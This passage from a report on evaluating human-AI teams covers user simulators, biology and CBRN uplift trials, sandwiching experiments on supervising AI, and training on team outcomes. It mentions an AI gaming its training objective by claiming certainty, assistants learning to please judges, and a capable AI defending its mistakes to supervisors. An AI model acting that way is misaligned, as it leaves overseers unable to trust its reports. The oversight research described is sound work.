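| Later repairs (hours) | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Changes per hour after repairs | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

The careful check is slightly more productive once repairs are counted, although the quick check looks more than twice as productive at delivery. The careful check takes five more hours but avoids two later faults, so it saves time overall if a repair takes more than 2.5 hours. The evaluator has to follow the work long enough to find the faults, and should count the harm they do to users as well as the repair time.

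Results per hour of attention is a useful summary, but it rises without limit as human time approaches zero, so it would favour a team in which nobody looks at the work. It is safer to set a required quality and compare how many hours each team needs, or to give each team the same hours and compare quality. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) recommends tracking the agent's questions to people and the total time taken, and comparing human-driven work, full automation and a mixture of the two.

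Low human time may also mean that people have stopped checking. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said that under time pressure they prioritized finishing the task over understanding how the AI produced the output. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't get longer as the agent's work becomes more complex. Either pattern is a good reason to re-examine a sample of approved work, though it could also mean that reviewers have become faster or the agent has improved.

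Spending more time doesn't always make checking better. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident even though they missed faults that produced no visible error. They had run generic checks that weren't designed to reveal those faults.

Averages can also hide overload. If agents raise 50 problems in one afternoon, people may take days to deal with them even if the weekly workload looks manageable. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies measure how long staff take to review and fix a problem after an AI monitor has correctly flagged it. It also proposes reporting separately the problems that AI agents resolve without human review. Otherwise a company's human review could appear faster when people were reviewing fewer problems.

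### Why the AI's share of the work isn't a measure of success

Some figures describe who does the work, such as Claude's share of Anthropic's code (above 90% in September 2026) or the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads. They don't show whether the result is better, or took fewer human hours, than it would have without Claude.

Suppose a developer who used to write 1,000 lines of code a week now writes 100 and accepts 900 from an AI. The AI's share is 90% whether the software has improved or got worse. If the AI then uses 1,900 lines to do the same job, its share rises to 95%, but the only change is that people have more code to maintain. Counting lines of code was also misleading in METR's 2025 trial. Shares of research are even harder to interpret, because they depend on what counts as leading a project and how one weighs a small experiment against a large one.

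When an AI writes nearly all of the code, the team's success depends heavily on how well people choose the tasks and check the results, so an evaluator can focus on those steps. To find out whether the arrangement works, a company could randomly assign teams different levels of access to AI and compare the human hours they spend per working feature, including later repairs.

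## Testing with simulated users instead of people

Testing an AI in conversations and long tasks takes a lot of people's time, and developers have to recruit people again when they change the AI. Many evaluators therefore use a *user simulator*, a language model that plays the human's part. A simulator can hold hundreds of conversations overnight and repeat them with the next version of the AI. Evaluators can also use it to test a system that isn't yet safe for the public to use. Kulveit and colleagues place simulators in the middle tier of their scheme. The results are only useful if they also hold for people, which four studies from 2026 tested.

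### How a simulated session runs

Much of the evidence comes from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A session has four steps:

1. The simulator receives a role that the agent can't see. In one task, a customer wants to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat, but only the thermostat if the shop has no suitable keyboard.
2. The agent receives the shop's policies and tools for looking up and changing orders.
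3. The two exchange messages, and the agent changes orders along the way, until the simulator ends the conversation.
4. A program checks that the final database matches the expected one and that the agent told the customer everything the task required.

Here the simulator only acts as the user. In some other tests, a language model also rates the result, for example by filling in a customer questionnaire. A simulator can make the agent's task easier by acting too helpfully, or make the same work look better by rating it too generously, and either error can occur without the other.

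### Simulated and real customers compared

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first changed only the simulator. The agent, GPT-4o, completed 67.0% of the retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. They ran each simulator only three times, so the exact gap is uncertain, but a developer could easily mistake a difference of about 9 points for an improvement in the agent.

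They then asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. To choose the tasks, they had GPT-4o play both customer and agent five times per task and picked three tasks at each level of success, from none out of five to five out of five. The simulated average was therefore 50%. With the American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. The two averages are close because errors in both directions partly cancelled out. The agent succeeded with Americans 30.8% of the time on tasks where every simulated session had failed, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where 60% of simulated sessions had succeeded.

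Part of the first error probably comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. An agent that succeeds on a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row, so new simulated runs would probably have produced some successes. The second error is harder to explain this way. GPT-4o averaged about 68% across all the retail tasks, so new runs would more likely have raised the 60% than lowered it. Each level had only three tasks, so one unusual task could have strongly affected either figure.

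The simulator also represented some people better than others. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 18 to 34, the gap was 18.9 points for Indian participants and 13.0 for speakers of Standard American English, but each of those groups had only about 40 people. Telling the simulator to be less polite improved the match for some groups and worsened it for others. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of attempts by the white speakers and 39.4% by the Black speakers, a difference that a company testing only with this simulator would not have discovered.

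Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations of each kind to see who had caused the failure. They blamed the agent alone in 48.9% of the simulated conversations and 24.5% of the human ones, and the user alone in 40.0% of the simulated conversations and 62.2% of the human ones. Simulated tests may therefore draw a developer's attention to the agent's mistakes and away from misunderstandings with customers. But the human participants were also playing a part, and someone following a script may overlook a detail that a real customer is unlikely to forget, such as which keyboard they wanted.

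### Cooperative customers and generous ratings

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people in the United States on all 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest.

The simulators made the agent's job easier by being more cooperative than people. About 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages and people in 15%. In one retail task, the person typed little more than a name and a postcode and needed eight turns, while GPT-4o wrote full sentences and finished in three. People complained more bluntly when the agent made a mistake, whereas simulators tended to politely suggest trying something else.

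To test the second job, the researchers had GPT-5.1 fill in the questionnaire that people had filled in about the same conversations. GPT-5.1 rated the agent higher than people did, by 55% of the scale for human-likeness and 18% for overall performance. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

An inflated success rate matters most when it raises some agents' scores more than others', because it can then hide differences between them. Suppose one agent asks about missing details and another guesses. Both might succeed 75% of the time with a simulator that provides every detail unprompted, while with people the first might succeed 70% of the time and the second 55%. Neither study can show how often this happens, because each tested only one agent with people.

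Telling a simulator to behave more realistically doesn't reliably make it more realistic. Zhou, Sun and colleagues combined behaviour, success rates and ratings into an index of realism from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, and people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. In a small test on 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and push back. Its politeness moved closer to people's, but it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as they did, and its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic either.

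### Judging a simulator by its effect on real users

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) compared user simulators by training assistants against them and asking people which assistant they preferred, rather than by judging how human the simulators seemed. They built two main simulators from the same language model. One followed a role-playing prompt from CollabLLM, an earlier method that trains assistants with simulated users. The other was fitted to what people had typed in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. They then trained a copy of the same small assistant against each simulator and used the same language-model judges to score the conversations.

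In the human test, 283 people wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. For at least five turns, they saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side and chose the better one each time. The first three rows of the table give the judges' scores out of 100 in simulated conversations.

| | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-playing simulator | Trained with fitted simulator |
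|---|---|---|---|
| Score with the role-playing simulator | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Score with the fitted simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Score with a second fitted simulator, new to all three | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |
| Share of people's choices won against the untrained assistant | | 50.6% | 58.1% |

The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator gained 20 points when tested with that simulator, but people liked it no better than the untrained one (95% interval 46.5% to 54.9%). Training with the fitted simulator led to a modest but real improvement (95% interval 54.3% to 61.8%), and the resulting assistant won 57.3% of direct comparisons with the one trained with the role-playing simulator.

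Testing with an unfamiliar simulator would have given the developer some warning, because the first assistant's gain shrank from 20 points to 12. But 12 points is still a large gain for an assistant that people didn't prefer. Part of it may come from the assistant learning to please the judges, since the same ones scored the training and these tests. An evaluator should therefore change the judges as well as the simulator.

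This approach gives the simulator its own external objective, which is whether real users end up with a better assistant. Realism scores can favor different simulators. UserLM-8B, a simulator also trained on WildChat, scored only 62.0 on Zhou, Sun and colleagues' index, well below the best role-playing models. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tasks and model sizes differ, but a simulator that works well for writing help may still imitate customers poorly.

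The drawback is that each test of a simulator requires training an assistant and recruiting people. Suh and colleagues also measured preference on English writing tasks, so the result doesn't show that the fitted simulator would improve work on tasks with a checkable answer. If the goal is to evaluate AI systems rather than train them, the equivalent test is whether the simulator ranks the systems in the same order as people do.

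### What high scores for realism can miss

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested the methods researchers use to score simulators. Its data came from 351 real sessions in which 348 people, using 23 languages, worked with AI agents on things like web apps, games and designs.

To replay a session, a language model first wrote a profile of the user's goal, requirements, style and reasons for stopping. The simulator then sent the user's opening message to a new agent and responded to whatever that agent produced. It couldn't repeat the user's later messages, because the new agent might have done something different from the original one.

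The researchers also introduced ten kinds of flaw into replays of the same sessions. In some replays, the simulated user approved broken work, favoured one agent, pursued a different goal or stopped too early. A good scoring method should give the flawed replays lower marks than the normal ones. Among the methods from three earlier projects, SimulatorArena's and SWE-Together's each detected six of the ten flaws, and VISTA's detected five. The behavioural part of Zhou, Sun and colleagues' index detected none, but it compares the habits of whole groups, so it can't be expected to notice one user with the wrong goal. No existing method detected favouritism towards an agent. On VISTA's measures, groups of simulated users who approved broken work scored higher than normal ones in about 99% or more of comparisons. A high score on these methods therefore doesn't show that a simulator can tell good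 work from bad.

This also happened when nobody had deliberately introduced a flaw. One user had asked for a YouTube channel package with a logo and banner. In two normal replays, one agent delivered the image files and the other delivered only text prompts for making them elsewhere. The simulated user called both "perfect".

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose their own set of measures, which detected all ten flaws. This is limited evidence that the measures work, because they designed both the flaws and the measures, and counted a flaw as detected if any one measure fell. The measures are also poor at sorting individual replays. With a cut-off that accepted 5% of the replays with flaws in the user's goal, requirements or manner, the best measure accepted only 10% of the normal ones. People shown a normal and a flawed replay picked out the flawed one only 56% of the time, when guessing would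 give 50%.

It isn't always clear what counts as a faithful replay. One simulated user scored lower on the researchers' intent measure for choosing a different YouTube channel topic from the real user's. But the real user had arrived without a topic and chosen one the agent suggested, so they might well have chosen differently if another agent had suggested other topics.

For an evaluator, the most useful of the new measures is agreement on rankings. The researchers ranked nine agents by how real users had reacted to their work, and then by how simulated users reacted. SimulatorArena's simulator came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.67, putting about 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the same order as real users did. It did not lead on the other two levels of measurement, group behaviour and faithfulness to individual users. The ranking from real users reflects their satisfaction rather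 than checked results.

### A procedure for using simulators

Simulators are best suited to screening, because they can quickly identify versions of an AI that break rules, lose track of the conversation or fail even with a cooperative user. Before rejecting a version, the evaluator should read some of its failed conversations, because GPT-4o sometimes succeeded with people on tasks where it had always failed in simulation.

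The evaluator should run the screening with several simulators, including at least one that the developer didn't use in training and, if possible, one fitted to real conversations. If the ranking of two versions changes with the simulator, the comparison is unsettled. A ranking that stays the same across simulators is more trustworthy, but it may still not hold for people, since simulators can share patterns of behavior.

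The next step is to test the remaining versions with people on a smaller set of tasks. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend covering easy and hard tasks in each domain and reporting whether the ranking holds. The participants should resemble the eventual users, including in their dialects. Distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 360 conversations per version. With only 50 per version, the test would reliably detect only differences of about 27 points or more.

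Testing a random sample of the tasks with people can also correct a simulated score. Suppose an agent succeeds on 75% of 500 simulated tasks. On a random 100 of them, it succeeds 76% of the time with the simulator and 64% with people. The corrected estimate for all 500 is 75 − (76 − 64) = 63%. Here, the corrected estimate is more precise than the human result alone only if simulated and human outcomes have a correlation above about 0.45 across tasks. Otherwise the evaluator should report the 64%. Each version of the agent needs its own correction, because a simulator may overestimate one version's success more than another's.

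Finally, the report should state which claims are based on simulated users and which on people. Simulations alone can support a claim that one version beat another with three named simulators. Claims about how often customers succeed, how satisfied they are, or whether some groups fare worse need evidence from people. Claims of augmentation also need it, because T − H requires the score of a person working alone, which a language model playing a person can't provide.

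## Measuring help with dangerous tasks and with supervising AI

A high score is good in most team evaluations but worrying when the task stands in for making a weapon. In that case, missing a real improvement is worse than reporting a false one. Researchers who study misuse call T − H *uplift*, the change in a person's performance caused by access to an AI system. To measure it, they give novices a harmless task that needs some of the same skills as the dangerous one, let some use AI and the others only the internet, and compare the results.

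Safety researchers also want to know whether people with AI help can judge AI work that they couldn't judge alone. The main difficulty is checking whether their verdicts are right.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest uplift trial in a physical laboratory. Earlier laboratory studies, such as the Los Alamos pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), had ten participants or fewer. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use AI models as well, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The five tasks modelled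 the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from.

The primary outcome was completing the three core tasks, which four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. People with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), but the difference just missed statistical significance. A larger share of them also completed 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. An unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

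### Novices at a computer

AI helped novices much more when they could do the whole task on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology questions and design problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers randomly assigned only the 47 participants with technical backgrounds. The other ten alternated between working with and without AI.

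On a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% with the internet and 41.3% with AI. Experts without AI, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question, scored 31.0%. The exception was a long virology problem, on which novices scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without it. Both groups had received the published paper describing the underlying method, which probably removed much of what the AI could have added. The choice of stand-in task can therefore hide uplift.

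The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found large gains in planning. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that, with AI, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as they were with the internet alone. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, protocols written by AI have proved feasible in a laboratory. The novice must still carry out the protocol, and most of Hong and colleagues' participants failed at that stage. AISI's internal studies found that novices with AI can also succeed at hard laboratory tasks, but this is evidence of uplift only if similar people fail without AI.

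### Why a null result is weak evidence of safety

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Based on the counts, the true success rate with AI could be anywhere from about 10 percentage points lower to 7 points higher than without it. That is fair evidence against a very large effect on people like those in the trial, but AI could still double the number who succeed. A trial would need about 320 people per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

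A developer who wants to claim that uplift is small should set the largest acceptable effect in advance, as the MASAI researchers did with interval cancers. The confidence interval here extends to 7 points, so the trial would pass with a limit of 10 points and fail with a limit of 5. The result would be "no significant difference" in both cases, so that finding is a poor basis for a decision.

Participants may also have been less skilled with AI than a determined attacker. They had four hours of training, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a failed experiment. People who used AI more didn't do significantly better at growing cells, so more practice of the same kind might not have helped. Still, in Zhang and colleagues' study the AI alone often beat the novices who used it. On a molecular biology test, the AI scored 49.2% and the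 novices scored 25.3%. An ordinary evaluation would count this gap against the team, but it is also a warning about misuse, because a novice who learned to rely on the AI's answers could nearly double their score without learning any biology.

The third problem is that the models are out of date. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a colleague re-examined the records of the 153-person trial in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looking at a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI arm as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that most lacked hands-on skill. But many had also requested wrong materials, and their notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked.

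The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore up to 12 / 29, or 41%, rather than 12 / 56, or 21%. The 29 may have been the more careful participants, so others might have done worse even with a correct plan. But bad advice caused some of the failures that looked like a lack of manual skill, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. They also found that these models handle poorly written questions better, which matters for novices. The 2025 result is thus a poor guide to what a novice could do with a current model.

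The trial could also overestimate the danger, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain materials, and did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. A member of the trial team writes for METR (2026) that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

### How developers use uplift results

Developers have often decided how to release a model on weaker evidence than this. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises uplift studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for small samples, missing control groups and methods too different to compare. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier uplift studies with only 8 to 10 participants. Anthropic's trials nevertheless contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Acting on a small study that finds uplift is reasonable if the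 precautions are a much smaller burden than the harm they might prevent, but a small study that finds no uplift doesn't justify removing precautions.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger study that Amazon ran before releasing a model. The study had 527 non-experts write plans for an imagined attack with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Some had the model from the start, some had only the internet, and others planned with the internet on the first day and revised their plan with the model on the second. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which had involved the model. Uplift counted as "material" if at least one score rose significantly, and by at least 10% of its scale, both when people wrote a new plan with the model and when they revised an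 existing one.

Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then added training data and content filters aimed at the problem, and in a repeat of the test the model no longer exceeded the limits. In all four domains, specialists had rated some of the model's instruction as equal to an expert's, from 19% for biological weapons to 69% for chemical weapons. Expert-level instruction therefore didn't always lead to materially better plans.

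The study has two weaknesses. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so the gain from revision includes whatever a second day of work would have added anyway. The groups were also fairly small once divided by weapon. With about 45 people using the model and 90 not using it, a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a standardised effect of about 0.5, and correcting for the many scores tested lowers that chance. The study could therefore have missed smaller effects in the other three domains, and so could the repeat test if its groups were no larger.

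The baseline matters as much as the sample. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the company's first open-weight model (one that anybody can download and modify) as a "Limited" risk for biological weapons. Beam scored 61% on a 2026 release of the pathogen test, the highest of 13 models and about twice the reference score for experts. The rating is consistent with that score because Reflection AI judges whether Beam adds materially to the danger from comparable open models, and several of those scored almost as well. This is the right comparison for a single release, but if five releases in a row each add 3 percentage points to what a novice can do, a developer could call every one of them immaterial even though they add 15 points in total.

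Trials also take much longer than release decisions. The 153-person trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The METR post proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker benchmarks that developers rely on in between. It also advises developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they need them. The plan assumes that a developer can tighten safeguards after release. But nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so its developer needs the evidence before release.

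### Checking people who supervise AI

When people supervise an AI, the team's result is a verdict on the AI's work. To test a method of supervision, researchers need people who can't judge the work alone and a way to find out whether their verdicts were right. The standard design is *sandwiching*, in which the AI knows more about the subject than the participants but less than a group of experts. The participants reach a verdict with whatever AI help the method allows. Researchers check it only afterwards, against the experts' judgment or answers already on record. This lets them test methods meant for a future in which everybody knows less than the AI, while somebody can still check the answers.

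Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran the first experiment of this kind in 2022. People chatted with an unreliable language model while answering exam questions outside their expertise and questions about texts too long to read in the time they had. They did better than both the model alone and their own unaided attempts, so the simplest possible method, chatting, achieved synergy.

Later work is less encouraging. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies in which people judged answers from an AI they knew was usually, but not always, right. None of the methods had an overall advantage. Showing arguments for both possible answers helped when the AI was wrong, but in the second study people who searched online became more confident in the AI's answers, even incorrect ones. The paper also re-analyses earlier, more optimistic results and attributes them partly to people having knowledge that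 the models lacked. If that is right, synergy in a sandwiching experiment with an old model may shrink as models acquire the participants' knowledge.

The form of the help matters too. *Human-AI Complementarity* tested eight ways of showing an AI assistant's output to people who checked facts, with a separate group of about 80 active raters for each experiment. Raters relied on the assistant too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, and were better at judging it when they saw only the evidence it had found. The researchers also had the AI settle the cases where it was confident and people rate the remaining 280. Assisted raters also judged some of the AI's cases, because people who get better with help may deserve a larger share of the work. However, the benefit of the best form of help faded once raters had practised, as noted in the earlier discussion of baselines.

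Overall accuracy is a poor measure of supervision, because a supervisor who approves everything from an AI that is right 90% of the time will score 90% without catching any errors. Evaluators should instead report the share of errors the supervisor catches and the share of good work the supervisor rejects.

### When no expert knows the answer

Sandwiching stops working when the AI knows more than the experts. Zhang and colleagues believe that this point is close, and that even experts can no longer reliably evaluate AI models. The pathogen test doesn't quite reach this point, because although experts who saw its questions for the first time did worse than Beam, other experts had written and validated the answers. Success is harder to measure on tasks for which nobody can write an answer key.

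AI graders don't remove the difficulty. Reflection AI had three models vote on whether free-form biology answers were correct, using experts' explanations and marking guides. All three were also among the 13 models being compared, so each helped mark its own answers. The guides limit how much this can distort the results, but without experts to write them, the vote would measure only whether the models agree.

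Researchers therefore use tasks where they can establish the truth another way. For example, they can plant errors in work that experts have already checked and count how many the supervisors find. Suppose the supervisors find 40 of 50 planted errors, and 24 real errors in other work. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the other work contained about 24 / 0.8 = 30 errors, and the supervisors missed 6. If they find only half of the real errors, it contained 48 and they missed 24. Researchers can't tell from the planted errors which estimate is right, because a very capable AI may make mistakes that nobody would think to plant, or defend its mistakes persuasively.

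Researchers can also test supervisors on questions whose answers emerge later, such as forecasting questions or whether a software change will cause a fault within six months. Nobody needs to know the answer when the supervisors give their verdict. But chance plays a large part in single outcomes, so it takes about 290 separate questions per group to distinguish supervisors who are right 80% of the time from those who are right 70% of the time. By the time the answers arrive, the AI may be obsolete. If supervisors block a plan, nobody learns whether it would have worked. A good record on common events also can't show whether supervisors would recognise a rare action whose harm appears only once.

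Researchers can also use problems that a computer can check, such as formal proofs or programs with thorough tests. People judge the AI's work without seeing the result of the check, which is then used to mark their verdict immediately and at almost no cost. Such problems allow large experiments even when the AI is far better than any expert. However, they can't show how well people supervise work that can't be checked this way, such as policy advice or a research plan, which is where human supervision matters most. An automatic check may also miss part of what the work is meant to achieve. Beam passed 23 of 28 scored attempts at a biological design task with four automatic checks, but as Reflection AI points out, a pass doesn't establish that the design would work in a laboratory.

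## Training AI on the team's result

A developer with a good measure of team performance can use it to change the AI as well as to judge it. The simpler way is selection: the developer tests several versions with people and keeps the one whose teams score highest. If five versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest score will be about 2.3 points too high on average, so the developer should test the winner again on new cases.

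Training on the team's result adjusts the model thousands of times in whatever direction raises the score. People can't take part in every adjustment, so developers replace them with a formula, a record of past behaviour or a simulated user. The AI adapts to this stand-in, including the mistakes it makes in representing people.

### Why a less accurate AI can be a better teammate

In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) worked out what this kind of training should aim for in a simple protocol. The AI gives an answer and a confidence level. The person either accepts the answer unchecked or ignores it and solves the case alone. The team gains 1 for a right final answer, loses β for a wrong one, and loses λ for the person's effort if they solve the case.

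| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 1 | −β |
| Solve | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

Let p be the AI's confidence, which the person takes as its chance of being right, and let a be the person's own accuracy. The expected payoffs are:

- accept: p − (1 − p)β = (1 + β)p − β
- solve: a − (1 − a)β − λ = (1 + β)a − β − λ

A rational person accepts when the first payoff is at least as large as the second. The −β cancels, and dividing by 1 + β gives the rule:

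p ≥ a − λ / (1 + β)

With a = 1, λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the threshold is 1 − 0.5 / 2 = 0.75. At a confidence of 0.8, accepting is worth 0.6 and solving is worth 0.5, so the person should accept. If the error penalty β is 5 instead of 1, the threshold rises to about 0.92.

When the AI's confidence is below the threshold, the person solves the case and earns 0.5 regardless of the AI's answer. Making the AI more accurate on these cases doesn't help the team unless it raises the AI's confidence above the threshold. In a hypothetical example, two AIs each handle 1,000 cases, and each is right exactly as often as its confidence implies.

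| | AI 1 | AI 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases at 90% confidence | 600 | 750 |
| Remaining cases | 400 at 70% | 250 at 50% |
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 82% | 80% |
| Team's payoff if the person is always right | 680 | 725 |
| Team's payoff if the person is right 80% of the time | 640 | 625 |

AI 2 is less accurate, but a person who makes no mistakes has 150 fewer cases to solve when working with it, which saves 75 units of effort. The team makes 15 more errors, which subtract 30 units, for a net gain of 45. Someone who is right only 80% of the time should accept any answer with at least 55% confidence. That person can use the answers AI 1 gives with 70% confidence, which makes AI 1 the better teammate, so training for the wrong person would produce the worse teammate.

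### An objective that rose while results fell

Bansal and colleagues tested the idea on two artificial data sets and four real ones. Two of the real sets covered credit risk, one covered re-offending and one covered deaths in hospital. They first trained models in the standard way, then trained them further to maximise the team's expected payoff. They couldn't train for payoff from scratch because an untrained model is unsure about almost everything, and the payoff is flat below the confidence threshold, so training had no gradient to follow.

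The table shows results for the simpler of the two model types, before and after training on the team's result, with a = 1, λ = 0.5 and β = 1.

| Data | AI's accuracy | Expected payoff | Payoff on actual outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk (FICO) | 72.9% → 48.2% | 0.487 → 0.500 | 0.575 → 0.500 |
| Credit risk (German) | 75.4% → 73.9% | 0.529 → 0.529 | 0.594 → 0.575 |
| Re-offending | 66.9% → 49.9% | 0.485 → 0.500 | 0.520 → 0.500 |
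| Deaths in hospital | 88.1% → 87.7% | 0.694 → 0.760 | 0.800 → 0.765 |
| Artificial example | 85.8% → 69.3% | 0.524 → 0.626 | 0.593 → 0.654 |

Across both types of model, the expected payoff rose in 10 of 12 comparisons, but the payoff on actual outcomes fell in nine, including all eight on real data. On the FICO data, training left the AI with low confidence on every case, so the person had to solve them all, and the team's payoff was 0.5. With the original AI it had been 0.575, so the training had removed useful advice.

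Bansal and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the quantity they trained on and the one they cared about. The mismatch persisted when they searched exhaustively for the best model on simplified data, so poor optimisation can't be the whole explanation.

Their formula probably accounts for much of it. It scores an accepted answer by the confidence the AI placed in the correct answer, rather than by whether the accepted answer was right. When the AI is 80% confident and right 80% of the time, the formula gives 0.6 for each right answer and −0.6 for each wrong one. That averages 0.36, although the team's actual average is 0.6. Since 0.36 is below the 0.5 for solving, training can push the AI to lower its confidence on answers that the person ought to accept. The AI can also raise its score from 0.36 to 0.6 by claiming to be certain, without getting any more answers right, and then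 the person can no longer rely on its confidence.

These experiments used a simulated person who was equally accurate on every case, believed whatever confidence the AI stated and never combined the AI's evidence with their own. Bansal and colleagues call for tests with real users, and warn that accepting confident answers without thought could be dangerous in practice. A developer who trains an AI on a model of the human should therefore check that real people get better results when the AI scores higher on that model. Kulveit and colleagues similarly say that evaluators should validate measures taken from logs of people working with AI before anyone optimises them.

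### Learning when to hand over a case

In *learning to defer*, the AI decides which cases to answer and which to pass to a person. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set out the standard objective, which is to minimise the average of:

(1 − r) × [AI is wrong] + r × [expert is wrong]

Here r is 1 if the AI hands over the case and 0 if it answers, and each bracket is 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The best rule is to hand over a case when the expert's chance of getting it right is at least as high as the AI's. This rule differs from handing over whatever the AI finds hard. The AI should answer on a blurred scan if it has a 60% chance of being right and the radiologist has 50%, but it should hand over another scan if it has a 90% chance and the radiologist has 97%.

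A count of errors changes in jumps, which makes it hard to train on directly. Mozannar and Sontag solved this in 2020 by treating "hand over" as one more possible answer alongside the diagnoses. On each training case, the AI learns to favour the correct diagnosis and, if the expert got the case right, also to favour handing over. They showed that this leads to the same rule as minimising the error count directly.

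The standard objective doesn't account for the expert's time. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) adds a penalty for each consultation, equal to 5% of the penalty for an error. Its system also learned to send images to the better-suited experts in a simulated group of three. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) considers congestion, since experts may also be busy.

Mou and colleagues deal with experts whose accuracy changes during the day. They cite a study of 197 radiologists in which the share of healthy scans correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Their system tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right, and hands over fewer cases when the expert seems to be getting less accurate. It beat standard learning to defer on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, but the experts in these tests were simulated.

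The system needs quick feedback on whether the expert was right, which is available only for cases it handed over. Quick feedback may be possible for photographs, but in breast screening the outcomes arrive far too late to reveal that a radiologist was tired before lunch. A hospital would need a faster check, such as having a second reader review a sample of cases.

Standard training also requires a record of the expert's answers to the training cases. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists other risks, including over-reliance on imperfect experts, error rates that differ between groups of people, and unclear accountability when a model and a person share a decision. The expert's mix of cases also changes. An expert who used to see every scan now sees only the ones the AI passes on, and may do better or worse on those than the old records suggest.

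### Practising with different partners

When a person and an AI act side by side, they often have no single answer to accept or hand over. Researchers study this kind of work with a simplified version of *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it for shared points.

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained some agents by self-play, or practising with copies of themselves. Self-play had produced very strong players of competitive games such as Go, where an opponent's mistake only helps the agent. But in a shared task, a partner's unexpected move can hurt both players. For example, one self-trained agent in a kitchen task used only the top pot, and waited there while its partner filled the bottom one.

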